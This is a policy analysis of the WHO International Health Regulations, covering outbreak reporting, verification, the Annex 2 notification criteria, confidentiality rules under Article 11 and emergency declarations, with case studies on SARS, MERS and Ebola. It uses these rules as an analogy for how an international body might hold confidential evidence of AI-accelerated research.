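# WHO Emergency Declarations and Confidential Outbreak Notifications as a Model for AI Warnings

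## The WHO's outbreak rules and why they are compared with AI warnings

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which governments report disease outbreaks, and other health events that may cross borders, to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. Governments make many of these reports in confidence. The WHO may use them to check and assess the event and to offer help, but with some exceptions it may not share them with other governments. If the event is serious enough, the WHO's Director-General can formally raise the alarm by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), as happened with COVID-19 on 30 January 2020.

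Confidentiality is meant to encourage governments to report outbreaks early. A government that announces an outbreak can expect cancelled flights, closed borders and lost exports, so it has a motive to wait. It risks less by reporting to the WHO in confidence, so the WHO should hear of more outbreaks. But the WHO collects these reports in order to warn people, and keeping them confidential can delay the warning.

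An international body that gathered evidence about AI progress would face the same trade-off. AI acceleration evidence means data showing that AI systems are speeding up AI research and development, such as how much faster researchers finish their work with AI help or what share of a laboratory's research AI systems carry out. The people best placed to collect this data work inside AI companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Their governments may also want it kept secret for security reasons. Other governments would want to know early, because a developer whose AI helps build its own successor might pull ahead faster than outsiders could prepare for.

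A holding body is an existing or proposed institution that receives this evidence in confidence. It would need rules on when to break that confidence. Health law has had such rules in force since 2007, and the WHO has applied them to swine flu, Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox. Their drafters did not have software in mind, so the comparison is only an analogy, but it is useful because governments have had to decide many times whether to report bad news about themselves.

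### The WHO and the force of its rules

Governments founded the WHO in 1948, and nearly every country now belongs to it. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, its mandate is to direct and coordinate international health work, and in emergencies to give aid that governments request or accept. Delegates of the member states meet every year as the World Health Assembly. *World Health Assembly opens* (2026), from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes the Assembly as the organisation's supreme decision-making body. The Assembly sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General, who reports to it on how the IHR are working. The official who declares emergencies therefore owes the job to governments that a declaration may embarrass, though no single government can appoint or dismiss that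 official.

The WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt regulations against the spread of disease, such as the IHR. Most treaties bind only the states that sign and ratify them, but the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024) explains that these regulations and any later amendments bind every state automatically after a notice period, unless a state tells the Director-General that it rejects them or wants to modify its obligations. The United States, for example, accepted the 2005 text with a reservation that its state governments, rather than the federal government, might carry out parts of it.

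This procedure helps to explain why almost every country is a State Party, meaning a country bound by the IHR. The Assembly can treat a government's silence as consent only because governments gave it that power in the WHO's founding treaty. A new AI body would need its own founding treaty before it could do the same.

The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that the IHR give the WHO no enforcement authority. A government that thinks another has broken the rules can raise the matter with that government, directly or through the Director-General, or start a formal dispute procedure. As of June 2024, no government had used that procedure against another. The IHR set no penalty for reporting late, though a state that does so risks its reputation and its neighbours' goodwill.

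### The rules before 2005

International rules on disease go back to 1851, when several European states met to agree on measures against cholera. Phelan and Gostin (2025) trace the later history in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*. In 1951 the WHO adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered six diseases: plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. The World Health Assembly dropped typhus and relapsing fever in 1969, when it renamed the rules the International Health Regulations. It dropped smallpox in 1981 after eradication, which left plague, cholera and yellow fever. AIDS, which doctors first described that year, was never added to the list.

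The old system also depended on governments to report outbreaks. At the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022, David Heymann, of the London institute Chatham House, said that a government notified the WHO of cases, the WHO distributed a weekly bulletin, and other countries then took countermeasures. Some governments did not report, he said, because they wanted to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies. By his description, a report led more or less straight to publication, and the WHO had no stage at which it could review the facts with the reporting government before neighbouring countries reacted. A health minister with a few suspicious cases just before the tourist season therefore had a reason not to report them.

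Member states asked for a revision in 1995 because, according to Phelan and Gostin, air traffic had grown and threats had emerged beyond the three listed diseases. The Assembly adopted one ten years later, after an epidemic pushed it to act.

### SARS and the rewrite

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus. The first known case occurred in Foshan, in Guangdong province in southern China, on 16 November 2002, though nobody recognised it until much later. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* gives a chronology in which the provincial government informed Beijing on 8 February 2003, twelve weeks after that case. Within days, the vice-mayor of Guangzhou, the provincial capital, said the city was coping. China also obstructed WHO teams that wanted to enter the country to investigate.

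Meanwhile, on 21 February, a doctor from Guangzhou carried the virus to a hotel in Hong Kong. Five days later, a hospital in Hanoi admitted a businessman who turned out to have the disease. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, alerted the organisation's office in Manila on 28 February.

The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and a second on 15 March, by which time it had reports of more than 150 suspected new cases from places including Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam and Canada. Heymann, who was then at the WHO, and his colleague Guénaël Rodier give an inside account in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004). The second alert named the illness and defined what counted as a case, so that doctors in different countries would look for the same thing. The WHO also began to advise travellers, at first in general terms. On 2 April it recommended that people postpone inessential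 journeys to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and on 23 April it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto.

The IHR provided no basis for any of this. In *SARS and International Law*, written for the American Society of International Law, the lawyer David Fidler pointed out that SARS was not one of the three listed diseases. The IHR therefore did not require China to report its cases, or other countries to refrain from certain trade and travel restrictions. The WHO could appeal to its general mandate to coordinate health work, but no rule specified when it could warn the whole world or advise people to stay away from a member state's capital, and no rule forbade either.

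In May 2003 the Assembly passed two resolutions, one on SARS and one on revising the IHR. In a further note for ASIL, Fidler reviewed the eleven steps requested of the Director-General in the SARS resolution and found that all of them fell within the WHO's existing work, so the resolution gave it no new powers. Press reports of new authority were based on the IHR resolution.

SARS is good evidence that an international agency can warn the public quickly without the consent of the country where the outbreak began. It is weaker evidence on confidentiality, because sick people had already turned up in Hanoi and Hong Kong by March, so the WHO could raise the alarm without publishing anything Beijing had told it in confidence. AI research that speeds up inside a company's own computers doesn't produce outside evidence of that kind, and a holding body might have nothing to go on except what somebody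 had told it in confidence.

The World Health Assembly adopted the rewritten International Health Regulations (IHR) in May 2005, and they entered into force in June 2007. They gave the WHO a legal basis for much of what it had improvised. *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma* describes how they replaced the short list of notifiable diseases with a duty to report, within 24 hours, any event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). States report through a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO must be able to reach at all times. The WHO also gained an explicit right to gather information from sources other than governments. The new rules created the PHEIC and gave the Director-General the final decision on declaring one, as well as the power to issue temporary recommendations to states, including on travel.

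It also limited these powers. Before acting on an unofficial report, the WHO must consult the government concerned and try to get the report verified. Before declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must consult that government and seek the views of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The recommendations that follow are not binding. Another limit is the confidentiality rule, which had no counterpart in the period of weekly bulletins that Heymann described. A Director-General who wanted to repeat the WHO's actions of spring 2003 would now have a firmer legal basis but would have to consult more people first.

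### Who is bound today

The IHR have 197 States Parties. WHO's *International Health Regulations* gives a count of 196, including all 194 WHO member states, but that count predates Palestine's accession in December 2025.

These countries are not all bound by the same version of the rules. COVID-19 led to the largest changes since 2005, and Phelan and Gostin describe talks on the verge of collapse before the Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. Among many other changes, the amendments added a higher level of PHEIC called a pandemic emergency. The Director-General formally notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024. States then had ten months to reject them, and the amendments took effect after twelve months, on 19 September 2025.

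Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because they needed parliamentary approval first, and they planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. The rejections by Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States look political and are based mostly on the view that the IHR intrude on national sovereignty.

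*Update from the World Health Organization*, a later set of WHO slides on health and aviation by Shideed and Barragán Montes, counts 184 parties under the amended text and no longer lists Germany among those outside it. The slides show nine states, including the United States, under the text as it stood before the 2024 amendments. Four more (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) were under an even older version because they had rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened the deadlines. Of these four, only the Netherlands also rejected the 2024 amendments. For the other three, the 2024 amendments were due to take effect a year later, on 19 September 2026, so the total of 184 may already be out of date.

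The United States also says it has left the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025. In *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the US health department (HHS) gives 22 January 2026 as the date of formal exit and blames the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its refusal to reform and its lack of independence. The WHO says the US notification is still pending before its governing bodies. The disagreement is about money the United States owes and has not paid. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that it had paid what it owed for the current financial year.

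Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a committee of the Assembly agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if some $280 million in dues remained unpaid. Suspending its vote implies that the United States is still a member, and Gian Luca Burci, formerly the WHO's chief lawyer, told the outlet that the WHO considers it one until it pays. The United States did not attend that Assembly, its first absence ever, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. Argentina has also announced its departure. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* records that, in Argentina's case, the Assembly took note and decided that no further action was desirable for the moment.

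Leaving the WHO does not by itself take a country out of the IHR, which states outside the organisation can also join, and Shideed and Barragán Montes still count the United States as a party. The duty to report outbreaks and the limits on what the WHO may release both date from 2005, so the United States formally owes the WHO the same reports as before. But the two now have fewer working contacts. HHS lists the recall of American staff from WHO offices worldwide and an end to official participation in its committees and technical groups. The WHO also lost a large funder, which Health Policy Watch says led to a 21% cut in its planned base budget and layoffs of nearly a quarter of its staff. Many of the leading AI developers are American, so a similar body for AI would be at least as exposed to a change in US policy.

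### The system in five steps

The steps usually happen in the order below, though they can overlap. For example, an emergency declaration is one of the events that allow the WHO to share a government's report.

1. Report: a government assesses an event and notifies the WHO within 24 hours, or the WHO picks up the news from another source.
2. Verify: when the news came from elsewhere, the WHO asks the government to confirm or deny it.
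3. Hold: the WHO keeps the government's information in confidence while it assesses the risk and offers help.
4. Release: once the WHO has established a release condition, a fact that permits disclosure, such as confirmed spread across borders, it may inform other governments and in some cases the public.
5. Declare: the Director-General consults the government and the Emergency Committee, then decides whether the event is a PHEIC.

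## How outbreak reports reach the WHO

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the WHO can receive the first report of an outbreak from the affected country's government, another government, or an unofficial source such as a doctor or journalist. Whoever sends the first report, the WHO depends on the affected country's government for most of the details.

### The government's own report

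An outbreak usually comes to light in a clinic or hospital, far from the office that deals with the WHO, so the current rules divide the work among three levels. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains these rules. Local health workers must detect more illness or death than is normal for the place and time, and report it immediately. A middle level, such as a province, checks the report and passes it to the national government if it is urgent, for example because the event is unusual and could spread widely. The national government must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours.

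If the assessment shows that the event may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), Article 6 gives the government 24 hours to notify the WHO through its National IHR Focal Point. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* gives the limit as 72 hours from detection, presumably by adding the two periods together. But the rules allow more time than that, because the 48 hours for assessment apply to the national government and don't cover the time a report spends in a village clinic or with a provincial official, and the 24 hours begin only when the assessment is complete. Neither period would have started during the twelve weeks before Guangdong informed Beijing about SARS.

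A notification must describe the event and any health measures the government has taken. The government must then keep sending what it learns, including laboratory results, the number of cases and deaths, and the conditions that affect the spread. It must also report any difficulties it faces and any help it needs. These duties cover more than infectious disease. Under Article 7, a government with evidence of an unexpected or unusual health event that may be a PHEIC must share all relevant information whatever the event's origin, which would include a chemical leak or a deliberate release. By December 2011, the WHO had posted 24 events reported by the United States on its restricted website for governments. Half involved influenza, and the others included botulism, contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill.

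When a health ministry is worried about an event but has too little information to complete the assessment, under Article 8 the government should keep the WHO informed and consult it about what to do. The government can also ask the WHO to help assess the evidence. The WHO must keep these conversations as confidential as a formal notification. The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the wording on consultation changed from "may" to "should", which is still weaker than the "shall" that governs notification. Consultation suits a ministry that is waiting for laboratory results. It could also suit one that would rather not notify, because it can keep talking to the WHO without conceding that the event meets the test for notification.

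Other governments have a reporting duty too. Article 9 requires a country to tell the WHO, as far as practicable, within 24 hours of finding evidence of a health risk outside its territory because an infected person, a disease-carrying insect or contaminated goods crossed a border. If this rule had existed in 2003, it would have applied to the businessman who fell ill with SARS in Hanoi. A government hiding an outbreak therefore has reason to expect that a neighbour will report it, but only after the disease has spread abroad.

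### Annex 2: which events a government must notify

*Global Public Health Security* explains that the rules were extended from just three diseases to any potential emergency. Governments then needed a way to recognise one, so Annex 2 provides a flowchart and a set of examples. WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* shows the 2005 version, which gives officials three starting points.

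The government must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. The official does not need to answer further questions.

Some other diseases always require an assessment because they have caused serious harm and spread rapidly across borders before. These are cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. The same applies to diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease. The government must assess an outbreak of any of these using the four questions below, but it has to notify the WHO only if the answers require it.

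The third starting point is any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. Countries apply the four questions to these events too.

People confuse the first two lists. The WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)* told governments that from 15 June 2007 they no longer had to report every case of cholera, plague and yellow fever. Yet *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012), a study commissioned by the WHO, combined the two lists when it described what governments must notify.

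The four questions each have sub-questions, and a yes to any sub-question means a yes to the main one:

| Question | Grounds for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | There are many cases or deaths for the place, time or population. The event could have a high impact, for example because health staff have fallen ill or treatment has failed. The country needs outside help. |
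| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The cause or route of transmission is unknown. The illness is worse than expected, or odd for the area or season. The country had eliminated the disease or never reported it before. |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | There is a link to similar events abroad. Something could carry the disease across a border, such as a patient's recent foreign travel. |
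| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Similar events have led to restrictions before. The suspected source is a product that the country has imported or exported. The event coincides with an international gathering or is in a tourist area. Foreign officials or international media have asked about it. |

A government must notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the four questions. If it answers yes to fewer than two, it does not notify "at this stage" and reassesses when it learns more. The examples in the annex are non-binding guidance.

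The fourth question is odd because it concerns how other countries might react rather than the disease itself. A government that fears a trade ban has a motive to keep quiet, but under Annex 2 that same risk counts towards a duty to notify. A call from a foreign journalist also counts, so even before examining any patients, a ministry that is getting questions from abroad has one of the two yes answers that require it to notify.

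The 2024 amendments did not change the four questions or the two-answer rule. They added a phrase to the flowchart's third starting point naming clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which would fit the first reports of COVID-19. The phrase makes it harder for an official to claim that nobody thought of using the flowchart, but its legal effect is modest. Governments already had to assess events of unknown cause, and the amendments did not add these clusters to the list of diseases that governments must always notify.

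### A worked example: unexplained pneumonia

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in a busy port city admits six adults with severe pneumonia within ten days. Tests for influenza and the other usual causes come back negative, and then two nurses who treated the patients fall ill. The province confirms the facts and informs the national health ministry.

An official at the ministry first checks the lists. Nobody has diagnosed SARS or a new subtype of influenza, so the government does not have to notify automatically. The cases don't match any of the diseases that always require assessment either. But they are a cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, so the official has to go through the four questions.

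The first question is whether the impact is serious. The answer is yes, even though six cases may seem few for a large city. An event also qualifies if it could have a high impact, and Annex 2 lists illness among health staff as a sign of that.

The second question is whether the event is unusual or unexpected. The annex's first example of an unusual event is an unknown agent, so the answer is again yes. With two yes answers, the ministry must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

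The official could stop there, but the remaining answers would probably also be yes. If one of the patients had been abroad in the previous month and the disease was spreading locally, that would suggest a risk of international spread. There would probably also be a risk of travel or trade restrictions, because SARS, a similar event, led the WHO to advise against travel to several places.

The official reached this result without knowing what the disease was or whether it passed from person to person. Not knowing the cause counts in favour of notifying. This is sensible, because officials could otherwise justify delay by saying they were waiting for laboratory results, which may take a long time for a new disease.

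The result is less certain without the nurses. The cluster is still unusual, but its seriousness depends on whether the official thinks six unexplained cases are a lot, or could become a lot. The official's judgment of the risk of spread may depend on whether anybody asked the patients about their travels. An official who wanted to avoid notifying could answer no to both questions. The memory of SARS would make a no hard to defend on the remaining question, about travel and trade, but people outside the ministry might not see the answers.

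### Reports from doctors, journalists and monitoring networks

The WHO can learn of an outbreak before a ministry fills in the flowchart. Article 5 requires it to collect information through its own surveillance, and Article 9 lets it take account of reports from unofficial sources. One of these is ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, an email list that has circulated news of outbreaks since 1994. According to Davies (2017), in *Infectious Disease Outbreak Response*, the ProMED team verifies messages before sending them to thousands of subscribers, including governments, laboratories, universities and journalists. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network is another internet-based monitoring service. Aid organisations and individual health workers can also contact the WHO directly.

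When the WHO receives such a report, it follows these steps:

1. It assesses the report according to established epidemiological principles.
2. It tells the government concerned what it has heard and, if the event may be a PHEIC, sends a verification request, a formal demand that the government confirm or deny the report.
3. The government has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request. Within the same 24 hours it must supply whatever public health information is available.
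4. The WHO offers to help assess the risk of spread and the adequacy of control measures. The offer may include international experts to support an investigation on the spot.
5. If the government does not accept the offer, and the risk is large enough to justify it, the WHO should share what it knows with other governments while it continues to press the offer.

The 24-hour deadline is short, but a government can meet part of it with little effort because an acknowledgement counts as a first reply. The "available" information may also be very little if the ministry has not looked for any. The WHO's request to China about pneumonia in Wuhan at the start of January 2020 tested this rule.

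The definition of verification matters more than the deadline. Under the IHR, verification means information from the government that confirms the status of an event on its territory. The WHO may have convincing reports from five hospitals, but only the government can verify them. The WHO cannot inspect a hospital without permission. Before acting on an unofficial report, it must consult the government and try to get verification, but it need not obtain it, so a government cannot block action forever by refusing to answer. Proposals to let the WHO act without consulting the government first have failed.

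The fifth step is the WHO's main recourse against a government that refuses to cooperate. The European Commission's marked-up text shows that the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" here too. The WHO used to be free to choose whether to share the information, and now it is expected to share it unless it has a reason not to. The old "may" still applies to countries that rejected the amendments, including the United States. The WHO must also take account of the government's views, and Article 10 sets no deadline after which an unanswered offer counts as a refusal. This step permits the WHO to tell other governments, but not the public.

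Article 9 offers little protection to the person who sent the report. The WHO must make the information available to states and may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified", so disclosure is the default. A doctor in a state hospital might mind being identified, though a news agency won't.

### Whether officials agree about what to notify

Much of this system depends on officials in nearly 200 countries reading Annex 2 in roughly the same way. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested whether they do in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization*. Between November 2009 and January 2010, they sent ten short fictitious scenarios to 193 focal points, of which 142 replied. The survey asked whether each event met each of the four criteria and whether the respondent's country should notify the WHO. The researchers also gave the scenarios to seven public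 health experts and counted an answer as correct if at least five of them agreed on it.

On the median scenario, 78% of focal points gave the same answer about whether to notify the WHO. Between 76% and 91% considered six of the events notifiable, but they were almost evenly split on the other four. A median of 82% of focal points agreed with the expert panel on events that the panel would have notified, but only 51% agreed on events that it would not have, so they were much better at recognising notifiable events than at ruling out the others.

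One scenario was much like the pneumonia example above, with deaths among health workers. Respondents largely agreed that this event was serious and unusual, but they split almost evenly on whether it carried a significant risk of international spread. They also disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue cases, perhaps because Annex 2 does not specify how large a rise must be to count as serious. Even the experts were divided over an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock and very rarely people.

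The officials did not always follow the two-answer rule either. Haustein and colleagues found that 64% of focal points broke it at least once, and that these breaches affected 15% of all assessments. Across the scenarios where the rule applied, 71% of focal points thought an event met two or more criteria but only 66% called it notifiable, so on balance they leaned towards not reporting. Following the rule strictly would have produced more false alarms without catching significantly more of the important events, so some of these breaches were good judgement. However, a government that wanted to hide an outbreak could use the same discretion to avoid reporting it.

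Fictitious scenarios show what officials think they should do, and people who know the WHO is paying for the survey may be more likely to say they would follow the rules. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) avoided part of this problem by using real events. The study took 175 appearances of emerging diseases from a list covering 1940 to 2004, starting with the most recent and working backwards. One investigator applied Annex 2 to each, using only information available at the time. Three experts, who did not know the investigator's decisions, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

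The experts chose 46 of the 175 events. Governments following Annex 2 would have notified 44 of these (about 96%), but also 80 of the 129 events that the experts thought unimportant. Only about a third of the events picked out by the flowchart were therefore ones the experts had chosen. Most of the errors came from the first two questions. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later judgement only half the time on seriousness and 58% of the time on unusualness, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions.

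The 96% figure shows how well the flowchart works when it is applied carefully. The investigator did not have to consult a minister or worry about losing tourism, and could probably recognise some of the famous outbreaks. Most of the events also came from the Americas and Europe, where surveillance is better. Even so, in both studies Annex 2 caught nearly every important event but also produced many false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues think false alarms are better than missed events while the WHO receives few notifications. Confidentiality also reduces the harm that false alarms do to the country concerned.

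The same reasoning would apply to evidence of AI acceleration. If a holding body wanted developers or governments to report at a low threshold, it would have to make sure that false alarms did them little harm.

### Whether the reports arrive

A sensitive flowchart helps only if officials use it and their superiors let them report the result. Anema and colleagues interviewed officials from 29 focal points and surveyed 133 between October 2009 and February 2010. About 95% of the officials said they found Annex 2 always or usually useful, 77% said they always or usually used it to assess potential emergencies, and 89% said 24 hours was a reasonable time limit for notifying the WHO.

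In the same survey, about 40% of focal points needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify the WHO, and officials interviewed said this made delays inevitable. When asked about their worries over early communication with the WHO, 28% chose unnecessary media attention, and 42% had none of the listed worries. More worried about alarming their own government (25%) than about trade or travel restrictions (18%).

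The focal points also depended on what other offices told them. Nearly all had access to data on new types of influenza, but only 29% had access to data on radioactive spills, and only 17% received surveillance data from national security agencies. Just 10% rated local officials' awareness of Annex 2 as good or excellent. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* drew on a 2009 survey answered by 47 of the 51 eligible US jurisdictions. Only a quarter of respondents used the WHO's flowchart in their risk assessments, but over 90% required doctors and laboratories to report suspected cases of the four always-notified diseases within 24 hours of diagnosis. Perhaps a list of named diseases is easier to write into local rules than the flowchart's four questions, which call for judgement. If so, reporting is weakest for new diseases, which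 are not yet on any list.

By 2019 some countries had never notified the WHO of a potential emergency. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13% of respondents said they never had. Of those that had, 76% based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5% said they had ever decided against notifying. One explained that the infected people had already gone home to another country, and another wrote "maybe fear of its impact". The true figure may well be higher, since officials who said yes would be admitting to breaking international law.

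There is less evidence on where the WHO's early information comes from. Haustein and colleagues quote a WHO report from 2009, two years after the new rules took effect, which found that focal points "are not yet a major source of early information to WHO on events". They thought the flowchart was unlikely to be at fault, and suspected poor surveillance, slow communication within countries, and politics. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Li and Li, 2019) gives a more favourable account of the Western Pacific. Li and Li, who both worked in the WHO office that ran communication with governments there, judged that it had served its purpose between 2006 and 2017.

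The surveys show that most officials know the rules and find them reasonable. None of these studies measures the share of outbreaks that the WHO first heard of unofficially, or whether governments notify it sooner than they did before 2007, although faster reporting was the main reason for writing the rules.

### What happens to people who report

Unofficial reports are supposed to make up for governments that stay silent, but someone has to send them. Davies examined two outbreaks in which governments discouraged people from reporting.

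In June 2012, a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, admitted a man with a severe respiratory disease. Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian microbiologist at the hospital, could not identify the cause. He sent a sample to Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and, by his account, another to the Saudi health ministry on 18 June. The ministry did not follow up and later claimed that Zaki had not mentioned his suspicion of a dangerous new virus. In September, Fouchier's laboratory identified the cause as a new coronavirus. The disease became known as Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Zaki informed the Saudi government of the finding and reported it to ProMED the same day.

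Zaki went to ProMED because pilgrims would soon arrive in Mecca for the hajj and might carry the virus home, and because he did not trust the Saudi government to warn other countries quickly. That same month, his warning helped doctors in the United Kingdom identify an infected patient. The Saudi government dismissed Zaki and revoked his visa, and he had to return to Egypt.

Health workers who used social media in early 2014 to allege a cover-up also faced threats. In May the Saudi cabinet ordered news media to quote only official sources on the disease, and the health ministry warned staff that they could go to prison for disclosing its information. But that month the government also sacked the health minister and his deputy for allegedly failing to disclose the full extent of the outbreaks, which suggests that some officials hid information from others in the government as well as from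 the WHO. Davies found only one public statement by Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, on how to treat reports of this kind. In it she urged governments to instruct their scientists, "because you're the boss".

The second outbreak was the Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013. Doctors suspected cholera and then Lassa fever, and a laboratory in Paris did not identify Ebola until March 2014. Guinea had no history of the disease, few trained staff and no diagnostic laboratory in the affected province, so better reporting rules would have done little to shorten that delay. The government obstructed reporting afterwards, when it agreed to publish only laboratory-confirmed cases and would not allow reports of suspected ones. Health workers then had to trace contacts and enforce quarantines with only a fraction of the relevant information.

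The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objected and repeatedly warned that the outbreak was worse than the official figures implied. In May 2014 President Condé accused MSF of exaggerating to raise money. An MSF epidemiologist later recalled a meeting at which the government insisted on confirmed cases only, and the WHO's representatives did not remind the government of its duty to disclose. A review panel that Chan appointed concluded in 2015 that the response was inadequate because the WHO had not listened to early warnings from MSF and others.

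Davies identifies three difficulties in these cases. If the WHO acts openly on a tip, it may expose the person who sent it. It also cannot protect that person from dismissal or prison. Finally, the prospect of unofficial reports may lead a government to report first, but it may also lead the government to control its doctors more tightly. This third difficulty is hard to test because doctors who are intimidated into silence send no reports that could be counted.

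Two cases cannot show how often this happens. Davies chose outbreaks that went badly, in countries with a record of political repression, and health workers elsewhere may report freely. The MERS case is also an imperfect example of the WHO failing to protect a source, because Zaki had written to a public mailing list. A promise of confidentiality from the WHO could have helped him only if he had trusted the WHO to warn other countries before the hajj.

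The cases are more troubling for what they suggest about the WHO's own incentives. The WHO needs a government's permission to send a team and its cooperation to get samples and case numbers, and an official in Geneva who backs a dissident doctor risks losing both. Davies recommends that the WHO publish consistent guidelines, based on human rights law, on how it will use Article 9, so that it does not settle each case by weighing the source against its relationship with the government. The WHO could adopt such guidelines by itself, but whether a doctor can safely write to it would still depend on the law and government of the doctor's country.

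## What the WHO keeps confidential and when it may release it

When a government notifies the WHO of an outbreak, Article 11 of the IHR governs whom the WHO may tell. The wording now in force appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The article requires the WHO to keep other governments informed, but the WHO must wait to release what a government has reported until the event meets one of several conditions. Separate and stricter rules apply to telling the public.

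### Article 11, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph requires the WHO to send all States Parties the public health information they need to respond to a risk, as soon as possible and by the most efficient means available. The WHO also sends it to relevant intergovernmental organisations where appropriate. It sends the information in confidence, so the governments that receive it are not supposed to publish it. Under the same paragraph, the WHO "should", a weaker term, pass on information that might help other countries prevent similar incidents.

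The second paragraph restricts this duty. It protects what a government tells the WHO in a notification, in a consultation about an unclear event, or in a report of a health risk it has found outside its own territory. The WHO may use this information to verify and assess the event and to offer help, but may not make it "generally available" to other governments unless the governments concerned agree or a release condition is met. The word "generally" seems to allow the WHO to privately warn one neighbour at special risk, though the article does not say so.

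News reports, messages on ProMED and the WHO's own surveillance fall outside this restriction, although the WHO must still consult the affected government before acting on an unofficial report. It is less clear whether the restriction covers replies to verification requests. Article 11 does not list them among the protected information, but they must include the details that a notification would contain, and a government could argue that those details deserve the same protection. A government therefore gets the firmest promise of confidentiality by notifying the WHO before the WHO asks, which gives it a small extra reason to report early.

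Any one of these release conditions is enough to lift the restriction:

- The Director-General has declared a PHEIC.
- The WHO has confirmed, using established epidemiological principles, that the infection or contamination has spread internationally.
- There is evidence that measures against international spread are unlikely to succeed, because of the nature of the disease or of whatever carries it.
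- There is evidence that the affected country lacks the capacity to carry out the measures needed to stop further spread.
- People or goods that may carry the disease are moving between countries on such a scale, or in such a way, that international control measures have to start immediately.

The last three conditions allow the WHO to warn governments before anyone has found a case abroad. A disease that people pass on before they feel ill might satisfy the condition on control measures, because checks on travellers would miss many of those infected. The condition on capacity is more awkward to use, because the WHO would have to conclude that a member government cannot cope while relying on that government for access and case numbers. Article 11 does not say how strong the evidence must be for any of the three, so the WHO must judge this itself.

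Once one of the conditions is met, the restriction no longer applies, and the first paragraph requires the WHO to send other governments the information they need.

The third paragraph requires the WHO to consult the affected government about its intention to release information. The government can correct facts, object or ask for more time, but it cannot veto the release if a release condition holds. If no condition holds, the government can keep its notification from other governments by refusing to agree to its release. The paragraph sets no deadline for the consultation, so the WHO has to decide when it has consulted enough.

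Under the fourth paragraph, the WHO may publish protected information only if it is also making that information available to governments, other information about the same event is already public, and there is a need for authoritative and independent information. Even when all three conditions are met, the WHO does not have to publish.

Read strictly, this means the WHO cannot be the first to tell the public what a government has notified. If nobody leaked the news, every health ministry in the world could know about an outbreak while the people living near it did not. But the affected government can publish its own information at any time, and patients, relatives and hospital staff usually talk during an outbreak.

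### The Event Information Site and Disease Outbreak News

The WHO informs governments mainly through the Event Information Site. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* describes it as a password-protected website for alerts about acute health risks with possible international implications. The site also lists every focal point's contact details so that national offices can call one another directly.

*IHR Operational Processes* (Hamblion, 2023) describes how technical experts at the WHO's headquarters, regional office and country office together compile each notice for the site. The notice covers the state of the outbreak, the local response, how the event measures up against the IHR criteria, and the WHO's risk assessment and advice. The WHO then sends the draft to the affected country's focal point for what Hamblion, who ran the WHO unit responsible for this work, calls "an accuracy check".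 Under this narrow view of consultation, the government comments on the facts but not on whether to release them. A government that disliked the notice could still use the check to argue about the wording.

The WHO has published the public counterpart, Disease Outbreak News, for more than 25 years. Each notice describes the outbreak and the disease and gives the WHO's risk assessment and advice. About 10 to 50 people help produce and clear each notice. That many reviewers should catch mistakes, but some of the delay before the public hears anything therefore arises inside the WHO.

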